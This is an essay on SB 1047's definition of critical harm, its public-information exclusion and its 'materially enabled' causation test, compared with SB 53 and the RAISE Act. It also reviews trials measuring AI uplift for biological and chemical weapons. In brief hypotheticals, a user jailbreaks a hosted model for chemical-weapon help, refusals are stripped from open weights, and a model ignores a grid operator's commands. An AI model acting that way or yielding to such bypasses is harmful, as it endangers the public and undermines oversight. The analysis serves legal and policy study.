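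Both the objection and the conclusion were correct. Category (D) did not list the ways in which the harm must happen, so the second answer did not rule out sexual deepfakes. The first answer did, because they can devastate their victims without causing anything like mass casualties or enormous damage. The point about cost is weaker now, since large general-purpose chatbots also make images. In January 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that xAI's Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days. Even at that scale, a court would probably not have found the harm comparable to those in the other categories.

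Fraud with cloned voices is different because the victims lose money. If an unsupervised agent had stolen $500 million by imitating people's relatives, category (C) would have applied without any need for (D).

California has let victims of sexual deepfakes sue the people who make or share them since 2019, according to Fortune. Morrison Foerster's *2024 Year in Review* describes newer laws that closed a loophole in the state's ban on revenge pornography. These laws protect individual victims, whereas SB 1047 would have applied only if the total harm was catastrophic.

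### Whether developers could test for an unnamed harm

The bill's opponents often complained that it was too vague, though they seldom mentioned category (D). In a letter quoted by the Senate Judiciary Committee, Chamber of Progress objected that developers would have to guard against "every conceivable harm - and many inconceivable ones". At the June hearing, the head of a San Diego weather forecasting company testified that people who build models "cannot be required to predict or prevent future harms". Ronak Daylami of the California Chamber of Commerce said at the same hearing that the latest amendments did little to reduce regulatory uncertainty.

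The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said that nobody had directly told her of any objection to the definition of critical harm, but her examples were the weapons category and the $500 million figure, not (D). The Senate committee's staff called some of the bill's language "arguably overly vague", but they meant the guidance developers had to follow and the repeated use of "reasonable".

The complaint nevertheless applies to (D) more than to any other part of the definition, because a developer can't test whether a model contributes to a harm that nobody has named, as it can test whether the model helps people make nerve agents. Chris Painter of METR, which tests AI models, told the hearing that checking for the bill's hazardous capabilities took weeks and cost at most a few million dollars. An open-ended search for other dangers has no obvious stopping point.

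The weather company's witness, who acknowledged that his own model was too small for the bill to cover, gave the example of an arsonist using a forecast to choose the driest day to start a forest fire. A forecaster would be unlikely to think of testing for this. If the fire killed 80 people, it would not fit the first three categories, so whether it was a critical harm would depend on (D).

Wiener answered such complaints by telling the hearing that legislators had waited too long to act on data misuse and social media, and had struggled to respond once the harms had happened. He had also told the Senate committee that it was not yet possible to specify all the appropriate safety guidelines, because the field would keep changing. He was talking about guidance, but the same reasoning supports a general category of harm. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who supported the bill, told the committee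 that forty years earlier nobody would have predicted how far AI would progress.

Both sides had a point, but the duty of reasonable care made their disagreement less important than it seemed. Reasonable care does not require a developer to prevent harms that no sensible person would have expected. Category (D) would therefore have mattered mainly for dangers that the list did not mention but that a developer had noticed or should have noticed. For example, if a company's engineers had warned that its model could black out the grid, the company could not have ignored the warning just because no attacker was involved.

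The legislature could still have made the bill clearer by limiting (D) to foreseeable deaths, injuries and economic losses above specified thresholds. That would have prevented most of the argument about elections and deepfakes.

### The criticism that the bill ignored present harms

Other critics thought the definition covered too little. Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from California, wrote to Wiener in August 2024 that the bill focused on hypothetical existential risks and largely ignored demonstrable ones, such as misinformation, discrimination and deepfakes. In a commentary that month, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li called it alarming that the bill did not address bias or deepfakes.

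Even some of the evidence that supporters used described a wider range of dangers than the bill's definition covers. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection opens its analysis with a letter from current and former employees of leading AI companies. The letter lists existing inequalities and misinformation as risks alongside loss of control.

The sponsors deliberately limited the bill's scope. Kagan told the hearing that it dealt with "an extremely narrow category of risks", such as another global pandemic, that the next generation of models might pose. Wiener acknowledged to the Senate committee that the bill would "not address all of AI's risks and harms", but called it a necessary step. He also presented it to the Assembly as light-touch regulation, a description that would have been hard to defend if developers had also had to prevent everyday harms.

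The limit also had a practical reason, because a biased hiring tool can run on a small, cheap model, and whether it discriminates depends largely on the employer's data and use of the results. Tests on models that cost over $100 million would miss most of these tools. The weather company's witness favoured regulating harmful uses and pointed to existing laws against fraud and impersonation. Many states have since passed or proposed rules of this kind. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* notes that most state AI laws and proposals deal with bias, discrimination or consumer deception, and treats the RAISE Act's focus on catastrophe as the exception.

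Lofgren and Li were therefore right about what the bill left out, but those omissions were a weak reason to reject it. SB 1047 left existing remedies for discrimination and fraud in place, and adding those harms to the definition would have made its vagueness much worse.

### How later laws closed the list

SB 53, the amended RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all omit the residual category. The list in AGORA's copy of SB 53 ends after its clauses on weapons, unsupervised conduct and evading control, and New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) repeats that list. Davis Wright Tremaine calls the Illinois definition "virtually identical" to the other two. New York had already left out the category in 2025, when the original RAISE Act's "critical harm" covered only weapons and autonomous conduct, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

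Under these laws, the blackout in the example above is not a catastrophic risk, no matter how many people it kills. The truck bombing is not one either, because a conventional bomb is not one of the listed weapons. A large developer that knows about either danger does not have to address it in its published safety framework.

Developers would still have to report some unlisted disasters afterwards. SB 53 has a separate reporting rule for harmful losses of control, which would probably cover a model that ignored the grid operator's commands, but not one that followed them and made a bad forecast.

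The lists will also be slow to change. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review several definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but "catastrophic risk" is not one of them. New York's new AI office can recommend changes to the law in annual reports from 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that New York's regulator, unlike California's, has broad power to make rules. But that power is for implementing the law, so a court might well strike down a rule that added a new kind of catastrophe. Adding one would probably require a state legislature to amend the definition, perhaps after the harm had already happened.

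With a closed list, developers know what to test for. Closing the list removes little protection against unforeseeable harms, because all three laws apply only to a "foreseeable and material risk". A disaster that nobody could have predicted would fall outside them even if they had kept category (D). Closing the list removes more protection against dangers that a developer can foresee but the legislature did not include.

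## The exclusion for publicly accessible information

The exclusion for information that people could find without a covered model applied to all four categories of critical harm. If a model only repeated an encyclopedia article, an attacker could have read the encyclopedia instead. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* explains that the bill was meant to cover only "marginal risks", not "bioweapon cookbooks" that can be found through an ordinary search.

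Few people objected to that principle, but it was hard to put into words. Legislators wrote three versions in seven months, and SB 53 contains a fourth.

### The "significantly more difficult" test

The early bill had no separate exclusion for publicly accessible information. A model had a hazardous capability only if someone could use it to enable a listed harm, and only if that harm would have been "significantly more difficult to cause" without a covered model. By 5 June, according to the text that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduces, the comparison was with a case where only covered models that did not qualify for the limited duty exemption were unavailable. Under this test, an attacker could still use smaller models and exempt ones.

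This test measured how much easier a model made it to cause the harm, whatever the reason. Suppose a group would need two years and a trained microbiologist to make a weapon from library books, but with a model's help would need only three months and no microbiologist. Even if every fact the group used were public, the weapon would be significantly more difficult to make without the model.

A commenter on *On the Proposed California SB 1047*, a LessWrong post about the early bill, defended the test as a sensible way to make foreseeability concrete and thought that whether a particular model would foreseeably cause harm was an empirical question. That is an advantage of the test, because researchers can measure uplift by comparing people with and without a model.

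The Assembly committee's staff thought the test excluded too many harms. They wrote that the bill might not cover an autonomous robot that goes on a stabbing spree, because the robot's creator "could just as easily have picked up a knife".

The staff had found a real problem, though their example is weak. A single robot with a knife would not have caused harm on the scale the bill required, and a person with a knife could not easily do so either. But if an unsupervised model stole $600 million through fraud, its developer could argue that a competent gang of human fraudsters would have managed the theft about as easily. The test would then have excluded harm that the model itself had caused.

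### The June replacement and its two flaws

Wiener and the sponsors told the committee that they had wanted to exempt only information that was easy to find elsewhere, such as online. The committee's amendment therefore excluded harms from information that a covered model outputs "if the information is otherwise publicly accessible".

This solved the problem of the robot, because a robot that stabs people is not outputting information. For the same reason, the exclusion would seldom have applied to a model that conducted a cyberattack or emptied bank accounts itself. It would have mattered mainly when a model advised a person who then did the harm.

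The staff called their solution "imperfect" and named two flaws. The first was that advanced AI would in effect receive the protections websites have under Section 230, the federal law that generally shields them from liability for what their users post. A forum is usually not liable for a bomb recipe posted by a user, and under the June wording, a developer whose model repeated the recipe would not have been liable under SB 1047 either.

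The staff did not explain why this was a flaw, but a model differs from a forum in that it composes an answer and can adapt it to the person asking, rather than hosting what somebody else wrote. The exclusion also had only a limited resemblance to Section 230. Section 230 blocks most lawsuits over users' posts, while the exclusion only removed a harm from SB 1047's definition and left ordinary negligence law in place.

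The second flaw concerned online information that had come from another advanced AI. If one company's model produced a dangerous procedure and a user posted it on a public website, every other developer could then say that its own model was only repeating public information. Wiener promised to keep working with the committee on the wording.

### The August wording

By the end of August, the California Legislature had added three conditions to the exclusion. The enrolled text required the information to be "reasonably" accessible to "an ordinary person" from a source other than a covered model or derivative.

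Calvin describes the change as a clarification. The exclusion would not cover information that only people with highly specialised skills can reach. Calvin's example is "the expert synthesis of obscure virology papers" to assemble and release a bioweapon. Each paper might be free to download, but an ordinary person would not know which ones mattered or how to combine them. Calvin says this synthesis "would constitute a critical harm", though under category (A) the weapon would also have to cause mass casualties.

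The new wording fixed only part of the second flaw the staff had identified. A developer could no longer cite another covered model as the alternative source. But if somebody had copied that model's answer onto a website, the developer could argue that the website was now the source. A court would have had good reason to look at where the text originally came from, since otherwise one careless release would have excused all later ones, but in practice it would often have been impossible to trace the text's origin.

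### Who is an "ordinary person"?

The bill did not define "ordinary person". A commenter on the *Guide to SB 1047* worried that the term set a low bar, since an ordinary person is not good at writing computer viruses. On this view, the exclusion would protect developers only when a model gave out very simple information.

Another LessWrong user went further, arguing that the ordinary person of negligence law knows that ice makes roads slippery but not much about computers or biology. Much basic textbook knowledge would therefore fail the test, the user said, and it was wrong to defend the bill by claiming that developers could not be liable for public information.

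One reply was that the critic had misread the exclusion, which depended on what an ordinary person could access, not on what that person already knew. Anyone can borrow a chemistry textbook and ask a small AI model to explain it. Another reply was that, even if the exclusion did not apply when a model translated jargon the attacker could never have understood, a court would still have had to decide whether the harm would have happened anyway. For instance, the attacker might have been able to hire an unscrupulous expert cheaply. The bill treated this question of causation separately.

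The critic also thought the result was unfair. If a brilliant teacher put bioengineering lessons on YouTube and one viewer out of millions built a weapon, nobody would hold the teacher liable, so the critic saw no reason to hold the developer of an equally good model liable. The other side replied that a model is more like a private tutor, and that a tutor who spent weeks helping one student solve the problems of making a weapon would face scrutiny.

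The first reply is right that "accessible" does not mean "known", and most of what is in an introductory textbook would have counted as publicly accessible. But access must mean more than being able to open a document. Anybody can download an open-access virology paper, so if that were enough, the words "ordinary person" would have added almost nothing. The most natural reading is that an ordinary person must be able to find and understand the information with reasonable effort. This reading still leaves many unclear cases, including most advanced textbooks.

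The word "reasonably" would also have needed interpretation. A journal article that costs $40 is probably reasonably accessible, but a manual that exists only in a foreign archive or a file that circulates in an invitation-only forum probably is not.

The test did not depend on who the attacker was. If a professional virologist used a covered model to save a week of reading, the exclusion would not have applied, even though the virologist could have done the reading. The developer would instead have had to argue that the model did not materially enable the attack. The exclusion would have applied to easily found information even if the attacker was unusually bad at searching.

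### Whether a synthesis is new information

In his virology example, Calvin assumes that combining public facts can produce information that is not itself public. The exclusion can be read two ways. A court could have asked whether each fact in the model's answer was publicly accessible, or whether the answer as a whole was.

On the first reading, the exclusion would cover nearly everything a model learned from the open web, because the answer could be traced back to public pieces. A developer could defend this reading by arguing that a recipe made of ten public steps contains no secret. But selecting and ordering the steps is often the hard part. An untrained person who is given the right six papers and told how they fit together is much closer to a plan than one with 10,000 papers and no guidance.

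Federal rules on classified documents similarly allow officials to classify a compilation of unclassified items if the compilation reveals something the items do not reveal separately.

The second reading is better, but it needs a limit. Any paragraph a model writes is new in its exact wording, and if that were enough, the exclusion would never apply. A sensible test is whether an ordinary person could have combined the information. An ordinary person could merge two encyclopedia articles, but it usually takes an expert to work out why two published methods contradict each other and which one to trust.

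A court might not have reached this result. Calvin worked for one of the bill's sponsors and was not a legislator, so a court might have given the virology example little weight. The text does not mention synthesis.

### Smaller models as another source

Covered models and their derivatives did not count as alternative sources under the exclusion, but other AI models did. Mowshowitz treats this as the natural reading in his guide and notes that the alternatives included everything that existed in August 2024. If an ordinary person could have got the same answer from a model of that generation, the developer of a later and larger model would not have been held responsible for it.

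The exclusion would therefore have grown as smaller models improved. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows how far it might have grown. Beam is an open-weight model for coding and reasoning that uses 23.4 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. By a common rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter per token, its initial training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the bill's threshold. Reflection then trained it for four more weeks on about 10,500 chips. That training is harder to convert into operations, so it isn't certain that Beam would have stayed below the threshold.

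A good argument for counting such models is that if a criminal can already get the same help from a free model, a second model that gives it adds little danger. But a developer could then have defended its own weak safeguards by pointing to somebody else's. Developers would have benefited most from the rule once a small model with no safeguards was widely available.

Safeguards on the smaller model complicate the comparison. Reflection AI reports that Beam refuses or redirects 88.9 percent of harmful requests, and information that a model usually withholds is hardly accessible to an ordinary person. But people can modify an open-weight model to remove its refusals and share the result, and downloading a modified copy takes much less skill than making one.

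### SB 53's version

In the text that AGORA reproduces, SB 53 excludes information that the public can already get "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. A foundation model is a model trained on broad data, designed for general use, and adaptable to many tasks. The definition sets no minimum size, so a small chatbot counts as a foundation model and cannot serve as the alternative source. A narrow scientific program might still qualify as an alternative source.

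The new wording also does more to settle the question of synthesis, because facts scattered over 40 papers are not "substantially similar" in form to a single set of instructions. However, SB 53 does not mention an ordinary person, which makes its exclusion broader for some technical material. If a model reproduces a highly technical paper that is free online, the information is public in the same form, even if only a few hundred people can understand it. SB 1047 would probably not have excluded that output. If the model rewrote the paper as simple instructions, the form would be different, and SB 53's exclusion would be hard to claim.

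The staff's earlier concern about AI-written web pages also applies to SB 53, because a website is not a foundation model even though one may have generated much of its text.

| Version | Test for the exclusion | Expert synthesis of obscure papers | Can a smaller chatbot be the other source? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | Harm not significantly more difficult without a covered model | Not excluded if it made the harm much easier | Yes |
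| June 2024 | Information "otherwise publicly accessible" | Unclear, since the papers are public | Not specified |
| Enrolled text | Reasonably accessible by an ordinary person | Probably not excluded | Yes, if an ordinary person can get the information from it |
| SB 53 | Public in a "substantially similar form" | Not excluded unless a similar synthesis is already public | No |

### Trials that compare a model with the internet

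The exclusion is based on the assumption that a model adds little danger when it provides information people could have found anyway. Researchers have tested a similar assumption by giving one group a model and the internet, and another group only the internet.

The first well-known studies appeared in January 2024, just before Wiener introduced the bill. RAND, a research organisation, had 15 teams plan biological attacks and found no statistically significant difference between teams with a language model and teams without one. OpenAI gave a similar written task to 50 biology experts and 50 students. With GPT-4, the experts' accuracy rose by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. Both studies used models from 2023, so they provide little evidence about current ones.

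Later trials were larger or more realistic. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on difficult questions and computing tasks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) and a pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), put novices in a real laboratory. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a study at Amazon in which people with little training wrote plans for attacks with all four kinds of weapon in category (A).

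| Trial | Participants | Task | Control group | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* | About 10 people with no laboratory experience | Make a precursor of insulin | Internet only | One more success with ChatGPT than without |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Eight weeks of laboratory tasks that model making a virus | Internet, with language models blocked | 4 of 77 finished the core tasks with models, 5 of 76 without |
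| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices, 47 of them with science or engineering backgrounds | Eight sets of biology problems on a computer | Internet, without language models | 4.16 times as accurate with models |
| Gupta and colleagues | 527 non-experts | Written attack plans | Search engine | Material uplift for radiological weapons only |

The two largest biology results seem to contradict each other. Novices who used models did far better on computer-based tasks but were no better at completing the laboratory work.

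Zhang's result is the stronger evidence of a gap between accessible information and usable help. The control group had the whole web and plenty of time, up to 13 hours for the longest tasks, but still did much worse than the novices with models. Those novices also beat experts on three of the four question sets with expert scores, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The questions were difficult, so the gap is probably smaller for routine facts. The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them, which suggests that the novices had not learned to use them well.

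In the laboratory, language models helped people more with starting tasks than with finishing them. Participants with models were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong's team monitored. In the task of keeping cells alive, 68.8 percent succeeded with models and 55.3 percent without, a difference just short of statistical significance. In a later analysis of the pooled results, models raised success on a typical task by an estimated factor of about 1.4, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 (a reduction) to 2.62. Refusals are unlikely to explain the weak result, since the models ran without safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests). Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model.

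Many people took the trial as proof of "tacit knowledge", the practical skill that comes only from experience. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reread the transcripts and found another cause. One task required participants to choose the right pieces of DNA before joining them. The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as having requested the correct materials. Only 12 of them succeeded, so the hands-on work looked like the main obstacle. But many had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used a combination and method that could have worked, and as many as 41 percent of those succeeded. The models had often given wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of the same mistakes.

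Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, also doubt that inexperience offers much protection, because the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. This argument and the reanalysis make the 2025 laboratory result a poor guide to how much a current model would help a novice. No published trial has repeated the eight-week experiment with newer models, so the size of the change is unknown.

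Amazon's study gives a reason not to treat good explanations as uplift. Experts rated the model's instruction as expert-level or better in 19 percent of the biological cases and 69 percent of the chemical ones. But Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as material only if it was statistically significant, was at least a tenth of the scoring scale, and appeared both when people wrote a plan from scratch and when they improved an old one. The uplift for biological plans did not meet that standard, but the uplift for radiological plans did, and Amazon changed the model's training and filters before releasing it more widely. In a retest, the model no longer exceeded the limits.

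The participants in all these trials had limited training. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that this is the wrong group to study, because models will make experts dangerous first. Anthropic reported in 2026 that PhD-level biologists scored 0.64 out of 1 on a planning task with a model and 0.37 with only the internet, though even the best plans were not fully workable. The phrase "ordinary person" in SB 1047 would not have exempted developers from considering such users, because it described who must be able to find the information elsewhere, not who might misuse it.

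The control groups also do not quite match SB 1047. Most of the researchers did not let the control group use any language models, which is close to SB 53's comparison with sources other than foundation models. To match SB 1047's exclusion, they would have had to let the control group use any model too small to be covered by the bill. Reflection AI came closer in a 20-person trial of biological planning that compared Beam with another model, Kimi K3, instead of with the internet.

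Keeping AI out of a control group is also becoming difficult. Zhang's participants had to avoid the AI summaries in Google's search results, and four of the 76 people in Hong's internet group admitted to occasionally using AI tools.

### Three kinds of output

In each of the following cases, an attacker uses a covered model's answer to help make a weapon that causes mass casualties.

In the first case, the model reproduces a web page almost word for word. If the page is free, in English and easy to find, the exclusion would apply under both SB 1047 and SB 53. Its application would be less certain if the page were no longer online, because the exclusion covers information that is currently accessible, and a model may retain text from a site that the authorities shut down years ago.

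In the second case, the model summarises three university textbooks. SB 1047 would almost certainly exclude a general summary of how a class of bacteria grows, since a patient reader could get the same understanding from a library. Under SB 53, the developer would look for a similar summary elsewhere, and would find many for a standard subject. The answer changes if the attacker has asked the model to pick out only what matters for a weapon and settle the points on which the books disagree, because few readers could have extracted that answer themselves, even with all the facts in the library.

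In the third, the attacker describes a failed experiment, sends a photograph, and asks what went wrong. The model identifies the likely mistake and suggests a change, and after several more rounds the experiment works. The diagnosis of this particular failure did not exist until the model wrote it, though general advice on common mistakes may be widely available online. The exclusion would be very hard to claim unless the mistake was common enough to be covered in any beginner's guide.

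Troubleshooting is also where the two laws differ most. Under SB 1047, the developer could have tried to show that a smaller model not covered by the bill would have given the same diagnosis from the same photograph. That defence would have succeeded more often as such models improved. Under SB 53, the smaller model's answer does not count if that model is a foundation model, so the developer would need to find a similar diagnosis in a source such as a manual or an old forum thread.

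## When a model counted as having caused or materially enabled a harm

Even if a covered model gave an attacker information not easily found elsewhere, the deaths that followed counted as a critical harm only if the model had "caused or materially enabled" them. The California Legislature did not define that phrase, so courts would have had to interpret it with the help of ordinary tort law, the law on compensation for injuries, which has long-standing tests for whether one event caused another.

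### But-for cause, substantial factor and superseding cause

An act is a but-for cause of a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. A driver who runs a red light and hits a cyclist is a but-for cause of the cyclist's injuries. A pharmacist who forgets to put a warning label on a bottle is not a but-for cause of an overdose if the patient never reads labels. In *Viner v. Sweet* (2003), the Supreme Court of California applied this test to clients who blamed their lawyers for a bad business deal. The clients had to show that they would probably have done better with competent advice.

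In most injury cases, California juries use a broader test and decide whether the act was a "substantial factor" in causing the harm. The California Supreme Court adopted this test for general use in *Mitchell v. Gonzales* (1991) because jurors found the older "proximate cause" instruction confusing. Under the state's standard jury instruction, a substantial factor must be more than remote or trivial but need not be the only cause.

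The two tests usually give the same answer, since an act is not normally a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it. They differ mainly when a harm has more than one sufficient cause. Suppose two people carelessly start separate fires, which merge and burn down a house that either fire would have destroyed alone. Neither fire is a but-for cause, but both are substantial factors, so neither person escapes liability by blaming the other.

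A superseding cause is a later event that keeps an earlier act from counting as a legal cause of the harm. If a contractor leaves a hole in the pavement uncovered and a pedestrian falls in, the contractor is responsible. If somebody deliberately pushes the pedestrian in, a court might treat the push as a superseding cause, because an open hole makes accidents likely but does little to increase the risk of a deliberate attack.

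However, a later crime does not always break the causal link. In *Landeros v. Flood* (1976), a doctor failed to recognise that a child's injuries came from abuse, and the child went home and suffered further abuse. The Supreme Court of California refused to treat the later abuse as a superseding cause as a matter of law, because a jury could find that a careful doctor would have foreseen it.

This rule would have made superseding cause a weak defence for most developers under SB 1047. The bill required them to guard against people using models for attacks, so a developer could hardly have called such an attack unforeseeable. The defence would have been stronger if a model had done something on its own that nobody expected. *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of California's later law on AI defences, notes that courts may struggle to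 apply foreseeability to systems that learn and act unpredictably.

### How "materially" entered the bill

In June 2024, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection drafted a definition that covered harms "caused or enabled by" a covered model or derivative. "Enabled" alone could have included very minor help, such as a model looking up the train that an attacker took to the target.

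In the bill texts published by CalMatters, the 3 July version kept "caused or enabled" in the definition's opening words and used "materially" only in a new exclusion for models combined with other software. The 19 August version changed the opening words to "caused or materially enabled" and made the same change in most of the developer's duties. It also added an exclusion for harms that the developer's own acts did not cause or materially enable. LegiScan lists one more amendment, on 22 August, before the enrolled text.

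The August changes also replaced "can" with "will" in the ban on release. Until then, a developer could not release a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it "can" cause or enable a critical harm. The new wording made it easier for a developer to rely on good safeguards.

The drafters missed a few places when they added "materially" to the bill. In the enrolled text, the clause on testing still requires developers to evaluate the risk of "causing or enabling" a critical harm. The omission would have made little difference, because a harm was critical only if a model had caused or materially enabled it.

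Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* supports the addition of "materially" and interprets "materially enable" as making a significant contribution, one that is "robust and counterfactually important to the outcome". He thinks courts would probably have interpreted the old wording the same way.

### What "materially enabled" probably meant

The bill's sponsors explained the causal test in two documents, and the explanations differ slightly. Calvin gives the example of an attacker who modifies a safe covered model to make it highly dangerous. If the attacker could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch, and the developer's model was no help, ordinary tort law would not hold the developer responsible. Calvin says the August amendment made clear that the bill did not override that rule.

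His example would seldom have arisen, because training a covered model cost more than $100 million and few attackers could have built one themselves. An open-weight model from another company would have been a more realistic alternative.

The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* uses the language of but-for cause. It predicts that judges would often ask whether the attacker "could" have caused the harm anyway, or "would not have done so" without the developer's activities. These are different tests. A trained chemist who made a nerve agent with a model's help might have been able to make it alone with two more years of work, but would have given up after six months. But-for cause depends on what would have happened, so the model is a but-for cause of the harm even if the chemist could have caused it alone.

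Trivial help can be a but-for cause of a harm without materially enabling it. Suppose an attack would not have happened without a model's reminder, because the attacker would have missed the only train. Few people would say that the reminder materially enabled the attack. The word "materially" excludes such help, much as the substantial factor test excludes remote and trivial causes.

Second, a model can give important help and still fail the but-for test. Suppose an attacker gets complete instructions for a weapon from two covered models made by different companies, and checks each set against the other. Either set would have been enough, so neither model is a but-for cause. Yet it would be strange to conclude that neither materially enabled the attack. The bill's exclusion for publicly accessible information supports this reading, since a developer can't invoke it just by showing that another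 covered model would have given the same answer.

"Materially enabled" is closest to the substantial factor test. The state would ordinarily have needed to show that the attack would probably have failed, or never begun, without the model. But a court could have relaxed that requirement if several models had each provided enough help on its own.

The word "enabled" probably also broadened the definition. It implies that someone else carried out the harmful act, so a developer could not have argued that the attacker's decision to attack automatically took the harm outside the definition. That argument would have been easier to make if the bill had said only "caused."

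SB 53 uses a simpler phrase. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection summarises a catastrophic risk as a risk that a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a model will "materially contribute" to the harm. A contribution can be important without being necessary, so this wording fits the case of the two models better.

### A worked example with invented figures

The effect of these tests is easier to see with numbers. The figures below are invented and do not describe any real model.

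Suppose 100 groups attempt the same kind of attack, and 2 would succeed without a covered model while 10 succeed with one. If the model never ruins an attempt that would otherwise have worked, 8 of the 10 successful attacks would not have happened without it.

Now suppose the groups are more skilled, so that 8 would succeed without the model and 10 succeed with it. Only 2 of the 10 successful attacks depended on the model. In general, if the chance of success is *p* without the model and *q* with it, the share of successes that depended on the model is (*q* − *p*) / *q*.

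In a civil case, the state normally has to prove that causation is more likely than not. If nothing else is known about a particular successful attack, the tests would work as follows.

| Test | Chance rises from 2 to 10 percent | Chance rises from 8 to 10 percent |
|---|---|---|
| But-for cause | Met, with a probability of 80 percent | Not met, with a probability of 20 percent |
| Substantial factor | Very likely met | Probably not met |
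| Superseding cause | Foreseeable misuse would not break the link | Same, but the state would probably fail before reaching this issue |
| "Materially enabled" | Very likely met | Doubtful |

Courts have used similar arithmetic in cases about drugs. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow*, families relied on statistics to argue that a morning-sickness drug had caused birth defects. In 1995 a federal appeals court applying California law held that they therefore had to show that the drug more than doubled the risk. The model makes success five times as likely in the first example, but only 1.25 times as likely in the second.

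The state might have cited *Rutherford v. Owens-Illinois* (1997), an asbestos cancer case, in response to the second example. The Supreme Court of California allowed plaintiffs to prove causation by showing that a company's product was a substantial factor in contributing to their *risk* of cancer, because nobody could trace a tumour to particular fibres. But an attacker's conversations with a model may show exactly what help the model gave, so a court would have had less reason to rely on risk alone.

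Such records could also have changed the result in either example. If the transcript showed that the attackers had failed nine times and succeeded only after the model found their mistake, the state could have proved but-for cause even where the average effect was small. The bill would have made this evidence easier to get by requiring developers to take reasonable care to ensure that a model's actions, and any resulting critical harms, could be "accurately and reliably attributed" to the model.

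A developer deciding whether to release the second model does not need to know which attacks will depend on it. If 100 groups are likely to try, the model will lead to about 2 extra successful attacks, each of which could kill thousands of people. A court could justifiably have found that risk unreasonable, even though the state would have struggled to prove afterwards that the model had enabled any particular attack.

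The calculation also assumes that the same groups would have tried without the model. If some tried only because a model was available, the share of attacks that depended on it would be higher.

### Models combined with other software

The exclusion for models "combined with other software" applied when the covered model added nothing important to the harm the other software could do. For example, a criminal group might add a covered model to its ransomware to translate the ransom note into the victim's language. The exclusion would apply because the ransomware would have locked a hospital's computers just as effectively without the model.

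The exclusion would not apply if the model searched the hospital's network for weaknesses and directed the ransomware's spread, because this would give the ransomware a new ability.

The exclusion's wording is awkward when the danger comes from the covered model itself. Suppose a chatbot with a search engine explains how to make a nerve agent, and the explanation comes entirely from the model. The model did not contribute to the search engine's ability to cause harm, so the exclusion, read literally, might apply to any resulting deaths.

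The sensible reading of the exclusion for models combined with other software is that it applied when the other software caused the harm and the covered model was incidental. A court would almost certainly have refused to apply it to every such combination. Nearly every model runs with other software, such as an app or a web browser, so that reading would have removed most harms from the definition.

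The same reading helps with scientific tools. A model might let a novice use a specialised protein-design program without making the program itself more powerful. A developer could have argued that the model therefore added nothing to "the other software's ability". The state could have replied that a program none of the attackers understood had no practical ability to enable an attack until the model made it usable. That reply is persuasive, because the bill was concerned with what people could do with a model's help.

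### The developer's "creation, storage, use, or release"

Under the third exclusion, a harm did not count unless the developer's "creation, storage, use, or release" of a covered model or derivative had caused or materially enabled it.

The exclusion would rarely have applied, because the list covers so much of what a developer does. Most harms that a model materially enabled could not have happened if nobody had created the model. "Storage" covers a developer that never releases a model but keeps the weights on a poorly protected server, and "use" covers a company that runs a model only for its own purposes.

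The exclusion would have mattered mainly when someone else had changed the model. Suppose an attacker takes an open-weight model that is weak in biology, trains it on private virology data, and uses the modified copy to help make a weapon. The copy materially enabled the harm, but it is less clear that the original developer did, because the dangerous knowledge came from the attacker's data. If other open-weight models were equally good, the attacker would probably have used one of them and got the same result without the original. If the original was much better than any alternative, its release would probably have contributed materially to the attack.

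The words "the developer's" are also ambiguous when one developer trained a model and another fine-tuned it extensively, because the bill did not specify whose conduct to consider. A court could have considered each developer's conduct separately, so that a harm met the definition if either had materially enabled it.

### A jailbroken hosted model

In the simplest of four cases, a company keeps its model on its own servers. A user writes prompts that bypass the model's safeguards (a "jailbreak") and gets detailed help with a chemical weapon that kills 200 people.

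The company was the developer because it trained the model. The user had no duties under the bill, since writing prompts is not training or fine-tuning, but would have committed serious crimes.

The deaths would have been a critical harm if the model's help was important to the attack, even if the user had broken the company's rules. The company had released the model, and the bill required safeguards on the assumption that some users would try to get around them. The bill also voided any terms of service that would have passed the company's liability under the bill to users.

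### Stolen weights

In the second case, hackers copy the model's weights from the company's servers and use the copy to plan an attack that causes mass casualties.

If hackers had stolen a copy of a company's covered model and used it unmodified in an attack, the company would still have been the developer, because the hackers had not trained anything. Their unmodified copy would have been a covered model derivative. The harm would have counted if the copy materially enabled the attack, even though the company never agreed to release it, because the company had created and stored the model, and both acts are on the bill's list of relevant developer actions.

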